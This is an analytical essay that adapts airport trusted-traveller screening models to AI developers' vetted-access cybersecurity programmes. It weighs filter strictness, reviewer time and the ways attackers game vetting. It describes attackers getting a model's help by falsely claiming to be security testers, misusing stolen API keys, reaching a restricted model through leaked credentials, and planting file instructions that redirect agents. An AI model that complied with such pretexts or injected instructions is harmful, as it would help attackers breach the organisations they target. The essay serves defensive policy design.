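The 2011 model assumes that the checkpoint always reallocates the effort it saves on trusted travellers, but its formula can also be used to work out what happens if it doesn't. Take the case in which 13.3 attackers got through, and suppose the checkpoint still cuts its effort on trusted travellers by 75% but doesn't shift that effort to anyone else. About 5 of the 7.5 trusted attackers get through, as before. The other 92.5 face the old level of screening, which misses 20% of them, or 18.5. The total is about 23.5, compared with 20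 if there were no programme.

The better background check would reduce that to about 21.2, still above 20. Without reallocation, nothing offsets the loss from each attacker who becomes trusted. But the checkpoint doesn't have to reallocate all the saved effort. By the same formula, moving about a quarter of it to the ordinary line would bring the total back to 20.

An AI developer that lifts safeguards for verified defenders and changes nothing else is like the checkpoint that lets through 23.5. To do better on this measure, it has to make its models harder for everyone else to misuse.

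### Reviewers' time

Human reviewers are the closest equivalent to checkpoint officers, because time they spend on one flagged conversation can't be spent on another. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, has studied how airports can ration this sort of resource.

*Risk-Based Policies for Airport Security Checkpoint Screening* (McLay, Lee and Jacobson, 2010) develops a method for assigning passengers to different levels of screening as they arrive. An automated system first estimates each passenger's risk. Because the airport doesn't know who will come next, it may use up its most thorough screening on low-risk passengers in the morning and have none left for a riskier one in the afternoon.

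That method needs an estimate of passengers' overall risk, and the estimate may be wrong. Lee and Jacobson (2012), *Addressing Passenger Risk Uncertainty for Aviation Security Screening*, showed in simulations that overestimating this risk led to more wrongly screened passengers and lower security than underestimating it. Updating the estimate as passengers arrived improved security.

The University of Illinois' *Risk-based passenger screening could make air travel safer* draws the stronger conclusion that screening every passenger intensively makes the system less secure. Jacobson calls full-body scans for all passengers "the antithesis of a risk-based system". The conclusion follows only if the airport's resources are fixed. An airport with enough staff to search everyone thoroughly would waste money, but searching low-risk passengers wouldn't keep its officers from finding dangerous ones.

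*To (Under/Over) Screen or Not to (Under/Over) Screen, That is the Question* (Jacobson, 2015) limits its argument to systems with low risk and tight budgets. When the risk is high, most passengers get too little screening no matter how the airport allocates its staff, and the authorities may have to shut the system down, as they did on 11 September 2001.

This research influenced PreCheck. A review by Albert and colleagues traces the mathematics that led to the programme and compares risk-based screening with screening everyone the same way. Its authors include Jacobson and a former TSA official who was a principal architect of PreCheck, so it isn't an independent assessment.

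Evidence from real checkpoints is harder to interpret. *Using Risk-Based Security to Quantify the Number of Firearms Missed* (Jacobson, 2020) uses public data on guns found at airports to estimate how many more went undetected. It suggests that putting more passengers through PreCheck may reduce the number of undetected "risky" guns. But it defines a risky gun as one carried by somebody outside PreCheck, so it assumes that members are safe and can't test whether they are.

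The argument about scarce resources applies well to a review queue: when people have to check a filter's results, a stricter filter can catch less. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a developer's staff can read 1,000 flagged conversations a day. A very sensitive filter flags 10,000 conversations, 10 of them malicious. Reviewers who pick at random will see one of the 10 on average. A less sensitive filter flags 2,000 conversations, including 9 of the 10 malicious ones. Reviewers can now read half the queue and will see an average of 4.5 malicious conversations.

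A trusted-access tier could shorten the review queue in the same way. Legitimate penetration testers probably trigger a large share of the flags, since their work looks like an attack. If staff read only a sample of members' flagged conversations, they could read more of everyone else's.

Participation matters here, as it does at airports, but the number of members is a misleading measure of it because frequent flyers take a disproportionate share of trips. Jackson and colleagues estimated that the 500,000 to 800,000 most frequent flyers could account for 10% of all trips, and 10 to 17 million people for half. PreCheck eventually reached the second range, with more than 6 million people enrolled and 7 million others taking part through other trusted groups, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

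In April, OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, a tiny fraction of its users. Those admitted might still produce a large share of the flagged security work, and that share determines how much reviewing time the programme could save. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the figure.

### Stricter filters for everyone else

Jacobson's argument applies less well to automated filters, which a developer could tighten for the public without relaxing them for anyone.

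A developer can tighten its automated filters only until they produce more false positives than it will accept, and a trusted-access tier can raise that limit. A mistaken block may leave a serious flaw unrepaired if the defender has no alternative, but it causes only a two-day delay if the defender can get verified in that time. Suppose the harm from refusing a legitimate user therefore falls from $10,000 to $1,000, while the harm from helping an attacker stays at $1 million. The developer should then refuse requests when the probability of malice exceeds about 0.1%, down from about 1%.

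Relaxing safeguards for admitted users could greatly increase the number of attackers who get through. Suppose a developer's filter stops 90 out of 100 attackers and blocks 10% of legitimate users. The developer then starts a programme that admits 7.5 of the 100 attackers, as in the airport example, and gives members a lenient filter that stops only 60% of the attackers among them. If nothing else changes, about 12 attackers get through instead of 10.

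Now suppose the developer also gives everyone else a strict filter that stops 98% of attackers. The total falls to about 5, but if the filter also blocks 40% of legitimate users outside the programme, it shifts a large burden onto them. A much smaller change would avoid a loss. Raising the share of attackers stopped by the public filter from 90% to about 92.4% would bring the total back to 10.

These numbers are also invented, and the reasoning assumes that defenders can be admitted. An independent researcher who can't qualify for exploit development, or a firm in a country the developer doesn't trust, gets the stricter filter without the access that was supposed to justify it.

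### What developers have tightened in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both combined restrictions on the public with easier access for vetted users. In February, OpenAI presented its first trusted-access pilot together with stronger baseline safeguards for all users. It acknowledged that, while it adjusted the new safeguards, they might affect developers and security professionals.

Anthropic made the link more explicit. It planned to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 only until it could better limit access to trusted users. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic acknowledged many of the blocked actions were part of routine professional testing. The strict filter came first, and the trusted route was a way to offset its effects on defenders. RAND's programme works in the opposite order, because lighter screening for some people makes stricter screening of the rest possible.

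Later changes don't show consistent tightening either. Opus 5's filters were looser than Fable 5's. Opus 5.5, released in September, had stronger safeguards again, but the notice shown to users attributed them to the model's greater capability and didn't mention the verification programme.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes getting that notice in the middle of a programming session. The filter stopped Opus 5.5's answer, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. This can happen even if the user typed nothing suspicious, because the filters also check files, search results and other material that the model reads. Van de Meer applied for verification and completed the process the same day. This is one person's experience under the older, single-tier programme, but it shows how a quick route to trusted access can make a mistaken block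 much less disruptive.

There is little sign that either company has moved reviewers' time from members to the public. OpenAI didn't mention doing so in its February and May announcements. In May, it paired its most permissive model with stronger verification, closer monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as giving security specialists models without the usual filters in return for accepting more monitoring.

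PreCheck members get less scrutiny overall, whereas members of these AI programmes get fewer blocks but more monitoring. This may be sensible, because members can do more damage, but it means that the programmes may not free up any effort to use elsewhere. It also means that the figure of 23.5 attackers is too pessimistic for a developer whose monitoring stops some of the harm that its filters no longer prevent. How far off the figure is depends on how quickly the developer notices misuse.

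These programmes might therefore meet RAND's condition mainly through stricter public filters. The companies maintain such filters, but they haven't shown that the filters are stricter than they would be if defenders had no other way to get access. Showing this would require figures on how many harmful and harmless requests the public filter blocked for the same model before and after a programme began.

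### Safeguards to keep for trusted users

In the RAND model, even the most trusted travellers get at least 25% of the normal screening effort. Jackson and colleagues call this minimum arbitrary but reasonable.

The minimum exists mainly because a trustworthy person can carry a weapon for somebody else. In 1986 Nezar Hindawi hid a time bomb in his girlfriend's hand luggage without her knowledge. The Provisional Irish Republican Army forced people with legitimate access to a site to deliver weapons there. No background check on the carrier would have revealed these plots, so detection depended on screening at the checkpoint.

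An outsider can misuse a trusted AI account even when the developer was right to admit its owner. A thief may steal a tester's login, a criminal may threaten an employee, or hidden instructions in a file may redirect an AI agent that an employee is using for legitimate work. Account checks can help against theft, and from 1 June OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection. In the other two cases the real user is logged in, so the developer has to rely on what the model is being asked to do.

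Under the cost rule, a developer should keep blocking whatever helps attackers far more than defenders, even for members who are unlikely to be malicious. For example, OpenAI's trusted-access level for GPT-5.5 reduced refusals for analysing malware or confirming flaws, but still blocked deploying malware, stealing credentials, hiding an intrusion and attacking other people's systems.

Another approach is to restrict where a member can use a technique. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. This suits a penetration tester better than a ban on exploits, because an exploit that is acceptable on a client's server would be criminal on a neighbour's. It gives less protection against a member who lies about the scope, since the model can't easily check who owns a server.

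Keeping a minimum level of screening for trusted travellers lets more attackers through if none of them apply to the programme, but can let fewer through if some do. The RAND formula can be used to estimate both effects. With the weaker check and half the public applying, abolishing all screening of trusted travellers would reduce the number of attackers who got through from 8.9 to about 6.8 if no attackers applied, because the checkpoint could devote even more resources to the ordinary line. If a quarter of the attackers applied, the number would rise from 13.3 to about 13.8.

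Those calculations understate the value of the minimum because they leave out people whom attackers trick or coerce. They also leave out a change in attackers' behaviour that the researchers expected. With no screening, the trusted line would be far more attractive to attackers, and one who reached it could bring a larger weapon. Similarly, an AI account with no limits would be worth more to a thief than one where the model still refuses to deploy malware.

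The researchers suggest that an airport could vary the residual screening at random, which might allow a lower minimum because attackers couldn't predict the screening. A developer could similarly have its reviewers read a random sample of members' work. Randomizing the model's refusals would be a mistake, because a refused attacker can ask again and a tester would never know whether a job would finish.

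Screening at admission and on each request also doesn't deal with members who turn malicious after joining. To address this, the RAND paper proposes repeating the background checks.

### Counting what defenders gain

The RAND model counts only attackers who get through. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out how frequent travellers benefit from a lighter search. This omission is minor for an airport, where travellers save a few minutes, but it matters more for an AI developer, whose main reason to have a programme is the benefit to members.

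A developer can compare the benefit to defenders directly with the harm from additional attackers. Suppose it admits 5,000 defenders, fewer refusals are worth $10,000 to each of them, and the programme lets through 3.5 more attackers, as in the case without reallocation. The benefit is $50 million. If each additional attacker does $1 million of extra harm, the total harm is $3.5 million and the programme is clearly worthwhile. At $100 million each, the harm rises to $350 million and outweighs the benefit. A programme that fails RAND's test can therefore still be justified for modest capabilities, but for the most dangerous ones the developer needs a better check or stricter limits on everyone else.

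Defenders' work also protects other people, which a traveller's quicker trip to the gate does not. When a tester finds a flaw and gets it repaired, no attacker can use it. In the case without reallocation, 23.5 attackers get through instead of 20, so total harm would be no higher than before if members' repairs reduced the average harm each attacker could do by about 15%.

The only large count of members' findings comes from Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited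 number of partners.

Relaxed safeguards were not responsible for all of these discoveries. Partners would have found some with public models or older tools, and Glasswing gave them a stronger model as well as fewer restrictions. Many partners were large organisations with experienced staff, so smaller members of the current programmes may find less.

Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that, despite many discoveries, it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A developer should therefore judge its programme by the number of flaws repaired, giving more weight to those that attackers were likely to find soon.

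Some of the benefit is available without relaxing anyone's safeguards. The Cyber Mission includes OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. A maintainer who receives a report from the scanner doesn't need permission to write exploits with the model. Joining a higher tier gives that maintainer only what it adds to the scans, but it provides most of the benefit for a penetration tester, who has to adapt an attack to a client's systems as the test proceeds.

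Relaxing safeguards helps defenders most while they have a head start over attackers, a period that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". An attacker admitted by mistake would also gain the largest advantage during this period.

Even a programme with a clear net benefit may be shut down after its first serious failure. The RAND researchers expected that some terrorists would eventually become trusted travellers, and warned that the political reaction to an attack by one of them could end a programme that had made flying safer overall. An AI developer has the same problem, because people can identify the victim of a break-in by a verified member but not the companies that escaped an attack because a member had repaired the flaw.

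## Keeping attackers from gaming trusted status

In RAND's model, the background check has a fixed chance of rejecting an attacker. Real attackers try to lower that chance. They can pay for a more convincing applicant, use access granted to someone else, or keep applying until they learn who gets approved. A check that rejects 70% of attackers in its first month may reject far fewer once they have studied it.

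### Four ways around the check

Attempts to game trusted status fall into four types. Each needs different defences, because the failure happens at a different point.

| Type | What goes wrong | Main defences | What the defences miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False application | The developer approves someone who isn't what they appear to be | Evidence that a third party can confirm, and records that take a long time to build | Genuine companies that apply on an attacker's behalf |
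| Misuse of a member's account | An outsider uses access that belongs to a genuine member | Account controls and limits on the number of users | Members who share their access willingly |
| Member who turns malicious | The approved person does the harm | Background checks, repeated over time, and safeguards that stay on in every tier | People with no criminal record whose attacks look like their usual work |
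| Repeated attempts | Attackers apply until one of them gets in, and learn from each answer | One application per organisation, and linking of related applications | Groups whose members have no visible connection |

Some rules work against several of these at once. Anthropic wants the name on each piece of evidence to match the applicant's, which makes it harder to borrow another firm's credentials. Organisations in its two higher tiers may add only people from the team named in their application, so a front company can't get approval for one respected tester and then give the remaining seats to strangers without breaking the rules. But an in-house team only has to give its name, leader and approximate size, not a list of members, so Anthropic relies partly on the organisation's honesty.

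### False applications

Makers of attack-simulation software have faced this problem for years. Penetration testers use the software to imitate real intruders, and criminals want the same capabilities, so several makers sell only to customers they have vetted.

One of these products is Cobalt Strike. Leaked chats from Conti, a ransomware gang, show that it spent $60,000 and several months getting a valid licence in 2021 (Krebs on Security, 2022). About half the money seems to have paid for the licence, and the other half went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. The vetting thus roughly doubled the price. That was a trivial sum for Conti, which took in at least $180 million that year, but it might have deterred a lone criminal.

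The company that bought the licence was real, so checking its registration would have revealed nothing wrong. The seller would have had to find out who would use the software.

Accounts differ on how attackers got Brute Ratel, a rival product. SC Media reports that its developer, Chetan Nayak, blamed a leak by an aggrieved employee, while Vitali Kremez, who ran the threat-intelligence firm AdvIntel, said former Conti members had set up fake American companies to pass the licence check. Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel* describes attackers using both routes. A stricter check on new customers would have helped against false applications but not against a malicious insider.

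The security firm Sophos found few cases of Brute Ratel misuse at the time, and none involving smaller criminal groups. This fits the idea that vetting mainly deters attackers with little money, though Sophos sees only the attacks its own products and investigators detect.

Nayak could revoke malicious customers' licences until a cracked copy appeared that anyone could run without one, as the SANS Institute explains. AI developers are better placed because members of a trusted-access tier receive a model's answers rather than the model itself. The developer can always cut off access unless someone steals the model.

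Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described attackers who lied about their status without applying for trusted access. A Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting its attacks as defensive tests. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days.

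This is the closest AI example of a false application, although no reviewer assessed the claim. It shows that a claim of professional status proves little when the only check is the model's own judgement. To make the same claim through a programme like Red Team Access, the group would have needed certified testers or an accredited firm. A state can arrange that, but it takes far longer than typing the claim to a model.

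Some attackers wouldn't have to fake their credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. An attacker suspected of links to ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could offer a developer real evidence of skill.

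None of these cases shows how often false applications succeed. The public knows about Conti's purchase only because someone leaked the gang's chats. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many criminals the sellers turned away. The researchers who tested shell-company providers could calculate one because they sent all the applications themselves.

### Access that belongs to somebody else

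Shellter makes software that helps red teams avoid detection by security products. In 2025, attackers used its Elite version to spread programs that steal passwords and other data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* quotes the company as saying its "rigorous vetting process" had prevented any such incident since February 2023. According to SecurityWeek, a company that had recently bought licences leaked its copy, and analysts at the security firm Elastic think all the attacks they saw used that copy.

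Shellter may well have been right to approve that customer, since the leak doesn't show that the customer was malicious. Its earlier record is harder to assess, because a company that learns of misuse from outsiders can't tell how many other cases those outsiders missed. In that instance Elastic found the misuse, and Shellter complained that Elastic should have told it sooner.

Attackers also use stolen access to AI models. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using only stolen API keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the keys were stolen from customers, and Anthropic's own systems were not breached. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell such a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's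 name.

These cases show the method in use, but the thieves used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. A key with trusted access would be more valuable because the model would refuse fewer requests. It would also make misuse harder to spot, since a penetration tester's account is expected to produce traffic that looks like an attack.

The best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involves Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that they reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group said it hadn't used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic investigated, and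 The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems.

This case falls between account misuse and an attack by a malicious insider, because the login was genuine but its holder seems to have belonged to the group. The access also came through a contractor, so even perfect checks on the organisations in Project Glasswing wouldn't have prevented it. Developers therefore need to apply their rules to everyone who can reach a restricted model, including the people who test it for them.

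In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, is not surprised by the leak. He estimates that thousands of people at the approved companies could use the model, and says that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. He also infers from the incident that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offers is how easily the forum did.

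Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% for a team of 25, 7% for a team of 75 and 86% for a group of 2,000. Anthropic's limits of 25 and 75 users keep the risk low within one organisation and make it easier to find the source of a leak. But if 100 organisations each had 75 users, at least one leak a year would be almost certain. A developer that gives thousands of defenders access therefore has to assume that some of the wrong people will get it too.

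The Mythos case is weak evidence of how common such leaks are. It became public because someone familiar with the group talked to Bloomberg and gave a demonstration. A group that planned to attack companies would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Members who turn malicious

In April 2026 a US court sentenced two American cybersecurity professionals to four years in prison each for ransomware attacks they carried out in 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, the two men and a third security professional agreed to give the BlackCat ransomware's administrators 20% of their ransoms in exchange for using it. One victim paid them about $1.2 million.

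The third man, who pleaded guilty the same month, was a ransomware negotiator whom victims relied on to deal with their attackers. The Justice Department says he gave BlackCat his clients' confidential information to help it get larger payments, and that he also harmed his own employer.

All three had real identities and relevant skills, and their jobs would have looked good on an application. Unless they already had a criminal record, a background check would have found nothing, and their requests to a model might have looked like ordinary client work.

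For this type of threat, the developer therefore depends mostly on safeguards that apply after approval. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion in every tier, and no penetration test requires a member to ask for help with a ransom demand. That rule wouldn't stop the break-in that came before the demand.

Three guilty pleas don't give a rate either, since they cover only people investigators caught. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but calculating a rate would require the total number of users and an estimate of how many attackers went unnoticed. That period also ended before either company had introduced tiers.

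The limited evidence on restricted models is encouraging. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, which it attributes to the models' safeguards. However, the models were available for only part of that time, relatively few people could use Mythos, and Anthropic describes its published cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse.

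### When attackers test the system first

In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argue that using profiles to choose which passengers to search is less secure than choosing at random, because a terrorist group can send its members on harmless trips, see whom the system flags, and then assign the attack to a member who wasn't flagged.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, examined this argument with a small model. It uses five quantities:

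- *C* is the chance that the system classes an attacker as high risk and sends them to secondary screening.
- *r* is the share of low-risk passengers whom the system picks at random for secondary screening.
- *p*₁ is the chance that primary screening alone catches the attacker.
- *p*₂ is the chance that secondary screening, which includes the primary check, catches the attacker.
- *T* is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the attacker will go ahead.

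An attacker faces secondary screening with probability *s* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*r*. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability

(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*₁) + *s*(1 − *p*₂)

In their example, a lone attacker knows that *C* is 60%, *p*₁ is 20%, *p*₂ is 85% and *r* is zero, and won't attack with less than a 25% chance of success. Without a trial run, the attacker has a 60% chance of facing secondary screening, where the plot succeeds 15% of the time, and a 40% chance of facing only primary screening, where it succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance is

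0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%

This is above the threshold, so the attack goes ahead.

Now suppose the attacker takes a harmless flight first. There is a 60% chance that the system flags them. If it does, they know that a real attempt would have only a 15% chance of success, which is below the threshold, so they give up. There is a 40% chance that the system lets them through, in which case they attack with an 80% chance of success. The overall probability of a successful attack is now only 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Probing lowered it because the attacker gives up if flagged.

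This result assumes the attacker works alone. If a group has two members and the system rates them independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The group can send a member the system missed, which raises its chance of success to 51%, from 41% without probing. With five members, the chance of success is 74%.

Probing can also backfire for a pair at other values. If *C* is 90% and *T* is 20%, two members who probe have about a 15% chance of success, compared with 21.5% if one of them attacks without probing. A larger group can still overcome this disadvantage. Chakrabarti and Strauss implicitly assume a group of any size whose members get independent ratings. Martonosi and Barnett reply that real groups are limited in size, and that ratings wouldn't be independent if intelligence agencies could recognise connections between the members.

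Random selection still offers limited protection against a group that has found a low-risk member. In the example, searching 20% of low-risk passengers at random would cut that member's chance of success from 80% to 67%. The airport would have to search about 85% of low-risk passengers to bring that chance below the 25% threshold.

### Where better screening helps most

The same model shows which improvement is most valuable. When *r* is small, the chance *Q* of foiling an attempt is roughly

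*Q* ≈ *p*₁ + *C*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Everyone goes through primary screening, but the extra protection of secondary screening, *p*₂ − *p*₁, helps only when the system selects an attacker for it.

Martonosi and Barnett guess that *C* is 50%, *p*₁ is 20% and *p*₂ is 50%, which makes *Q* 35%. Improving the basic check by 5 percentage points raises *Q* by 5 points, provided that secondary screening improves by the same amount. To get the same gain, the airport would otherwise have to raise *C* by about 17 points by identifying attackers better, or improve secondary screening alone by 10 points.

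The condition about secondary screening is reasonable for something like a new metal detector that also senses explosives, because selected passengers go through it too. If *p*₂ instead stays at 50%, a 5-point gain in *p*₁ raises *Q* by only 2.5 points, no more than a 5-point gain in *p*₂ alone.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show why identifying risky people isn't enough. The airlines' profiling system flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and staff selected three more because of problems with their travel documents, but all nine still boarded. Extra screening at the time didn't look for box cutters, so even a perfect profile wouldn't have helped much.

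Deterrence can multiply the value of an improvement. Nobody knows the terrorists' threshold, the lowest chance of success at which they would attempt an attack, so Martonosi and Barnett treat every value from 25% to 75% as equally likely. When *Q* is 35%, an attempt has a 65% chance of success, which is enough for 80% of the possible thresholds. The overall chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%. When *Q* rises to 40%, an attempt has a 60% chance of success, which is enough for only 70% of the thresholds, and the overall chance falls to 42%. A 5-point improvement at the checkpoint thus reduces the chance of a successful attack by 10 points. Martonosi and Barnett recognize that this doubling depends on the assumed thresholds, and they don't offer their results as policy recommendations.

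The formula also applies to trusted-access programmes if *C* is the chance that the developer refuses an attacker trusted status, *p*₁ is the chance that the safeguards for members stop the attacker, and *p*₂ is the chance that the stricter public safeguards do. The protections that apply in every tier, such as a trained refusal to deploy malware, are the equivalent of primary screening. Improving them helps against all four types of gaming, including stolen accounts and malicious members, whereas a better application check helps mainly against false applications. Tightening only the public filter raises *p*₂ but not *p*₁, so it does not affect attackers who are already members.

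### Whether rejection deters AI attackers

Probing backfires in Martonosi and Barnett's example only because the attacker gives up after bad news. Whether attackers do so depends on what they have to lose. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

*T* = *L*/(*G* + *L*)

A terrorist caught with a bomb faces prison and may expose the rest of the group, so *L* is large and the threshold could be high. A rejected applicant usually loses a little time. If that time is worth $100 and trusted access is worth $100,000, the threshold is only about 0.1%.

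Instead of giving up, a rejected applicant can attempt the attack with the public model or reapply to Anthropic after seven days. The table adapts the airport example to this situation. It assumes that the check rejects an attacker 60% of the time, that members' safeguards stop 20% of attacks and public safeguards stop 85%, and that each decision is independent.

| What the attacker does | Chance of a successful attack |
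|---|---|
| Applies once and gives up if rejected | 32% |
| Applies once, then uses the public model | 41% |
| Applies up to twice, then uses the public model | 57% |
| Applies up to three times, then uses the public model | 66% |
| Applies up to five times, then uses the public model | 75% |

The deterrent effect is gone by the second row, and repeated applications then make matters worse. But if reviewers always reach the same decision on the same evidence, the attacker stays at 41% until they can produce new evidence.

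How hard it is to get new evidence therefore matters more than the seven-day wait. An attacker who applied for Red Team Access as a small, unaccredited testing firm would have to wait a year for another front company to qualify, or buy an older one. An attacker seeking Defense Access can easily try again if they can recruit other people to apply.

Attackers learn something from every decision. An applicant who asks for Red Team Access and receives only Defense Access can infer that they passed the identity check but their other evidence fell short. Hiding the criteria would protect a developer only for a while, because a group that applied often enough would work out many of them. Developers would be safer asking for evidence that is hard to fake even when everyone knows it is required.

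One case shows how persistent an attacker can be. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies turned to the AI industry and attacked about thirty companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen avenues and failed at every one. Most or all of these were attempted thefts rather than applications for access, but repeated failure clearly didn't deter the attacker. The case doesn't show that attackers in general are undeterred, because those who gave up early or never tried wouldn't appear in a report of this kind.

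Deterrence is more likely to work on real members. A penetration tester who misuses a verified account risks prosecution and the loss of their career, so *L* and *T* are both large. An identity check is therefore more likely to deter a genuine professional from turning malicious than to deter someone who applies under a false name.

Attackers who probe the screening also give the developer information. Ten harmless trips by ten passengers look like ordinary travel, but ten applications from supposedly unrelated companies may share an address, a client reference or wording. If the developer links them, one exposed front company can lead to the others, and each further application puts the whole group at risk. This makes a failed application more damaging to attackers, which a longer waiting period would not do.

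### Screening an attacker who is watching

Random searches are harder to game than a fixed profile, but screeners still have to decide how many people to search in each group. Researchers have studied this as a threat screening game, a kind of Stackelberg game in which the screener commits to a policy and the attacker observes it before choosing the best response. The attacker knows the search probabilities but not which individuals the screener will pick.

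*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker et al., 2018) describes the basic version of the airport screening problem. The airport groups passengers by flight and risk level, and can send them to different combinations of equipment, such as an X-ray machine with a metal detector. Each machine can screen a limited number of people. The attacker chooses a flight, but the system assigns the risk level. The airport chooses the random allocation with the best expected result, assuming the attacker will pick the weakest point.

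The same reasoning works for reviewing applications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 100 applications a week, half from established firms and half from new ones, and has time to review 50 of them thoroughly. A thorough review catches 80% of attackers. A quick check catches 40% of those who pose as established firms and 20% of those who pose as new ones.

| Applications reviewed thoroughly | Attackers caught posing as established firms | Attackers caught posing as new firms | Caught if attackers choose the easier route |
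|---|---|---|---|
| All new firms, no established ones | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Half of each | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of new firms, 40% of established ones | 56% | 56% | 56% |

If screening concentrates on new firms, where the quick check is weakest, an attacker who knows the policy will pose as an established firm. The best policy gives new firms somewhat more attention while leaving attackers no easier route through either group.

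Repeated applications can undo this advantage. If the developer chose randomly each time, an attacker who applied three times would have an 82% chance of getting in at least once. The developer should instead make the random choice once for each applicant, so that a firm selected for thorough review gets one whenever it reapplies.

Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2019) made the airport version more realistic in *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning*. Passengers arrive in bursts before flights, but early models assumed that the airport knew how many would arrive each hour and could screen them all within that hour. The researchers' system decides how to screen each passenger on arrival, based on the current queues. It minimises the average wait while keeping the risk below a fixed limit, even against an attacker who makes the best possible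 choice. In their experiments, it reduced delays by 25% on average compared with earlier methods, at the same level of risk.

A fixed limit on risk would suit AI developers too. A developer could decide how much risk to accept in each tier and then approve applicants as quickly as that limit allows, instead of weighing security against wait times whenever demand rises.

However, the games make two assumptions that are weaker for AI. They treat the detection rate of each screening method as known, but no developer has published the share of false applications that its reviewers catch. They also assume that attackers can't control their risk level. Conti paid a legitimate company $30,000 to buy a licence on its behalf, which in effect lowered its risk level. A developer should therefore be wary of precise answers from these games, but it can still use the general rule that no category of applicant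 should be exempt from thorough review.

There is also little evidence from real checkpoints. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers have tested threat screening games with data from real airports, but it doesn't describe any airport using one. For about ten years, police at Los Angeles airport used a related game to plan patrols, and the Federal Air Marshal Service used another to assign marshals to flights. Attacks are so rare that neither agency could directly measure how many its game had prevented.

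The clearest test took place on the Los Angeles subway, where fare evasion is common and easy to count. Over 21 days in 2013, patrols planned with a game-theoretic model caught significantly more fare dodgers than ordinary patrols. A developer could run a similar comparison by alternating between two review policies, but could count only the false applications its reviewers recognised.

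## Watching admitted users and withdrawing access

Vetting assesses an applicant only as they are when they apply. Someone may later steal the account, a tester may leave their firm and keep a working login, or an honest user may become willing to do harm. A firm can also be sold, which gives its new owners the access that the developer granted to the old ones.

### How often to repeat the check

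Jackson and colleagues consider how long a trusted traveller who becomes a terrorist would keep the lighter screening. It would last until the next background check, or longer if that check missed the change. The existing programmes they looked at re-checked members at most once every five years, and some never did. About half of attacks by international terrorist groups took more than a month to prepare. The researchers judge that, if the trusted line had much lighter screening, six months or more would be too long for someone to keep trusted status after turning. They suggest one or two re-checks a year, at partly random times.

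Random checks are harder to plan around than fixed ones, but the average wait for the next check is longer. If checks come on fixed dates every six months, a member who plans around them has six months to act. If checks come at completely random times, averaging two a year, there is a 63% chance of at least one in any six months. But a member who becomes malicious without planning around the dates would wait an average of six months for the next random check, compared with three for the next fixed one. A programme can get some of both benefits by setting a maximum gap between checks and adding surprise checks.

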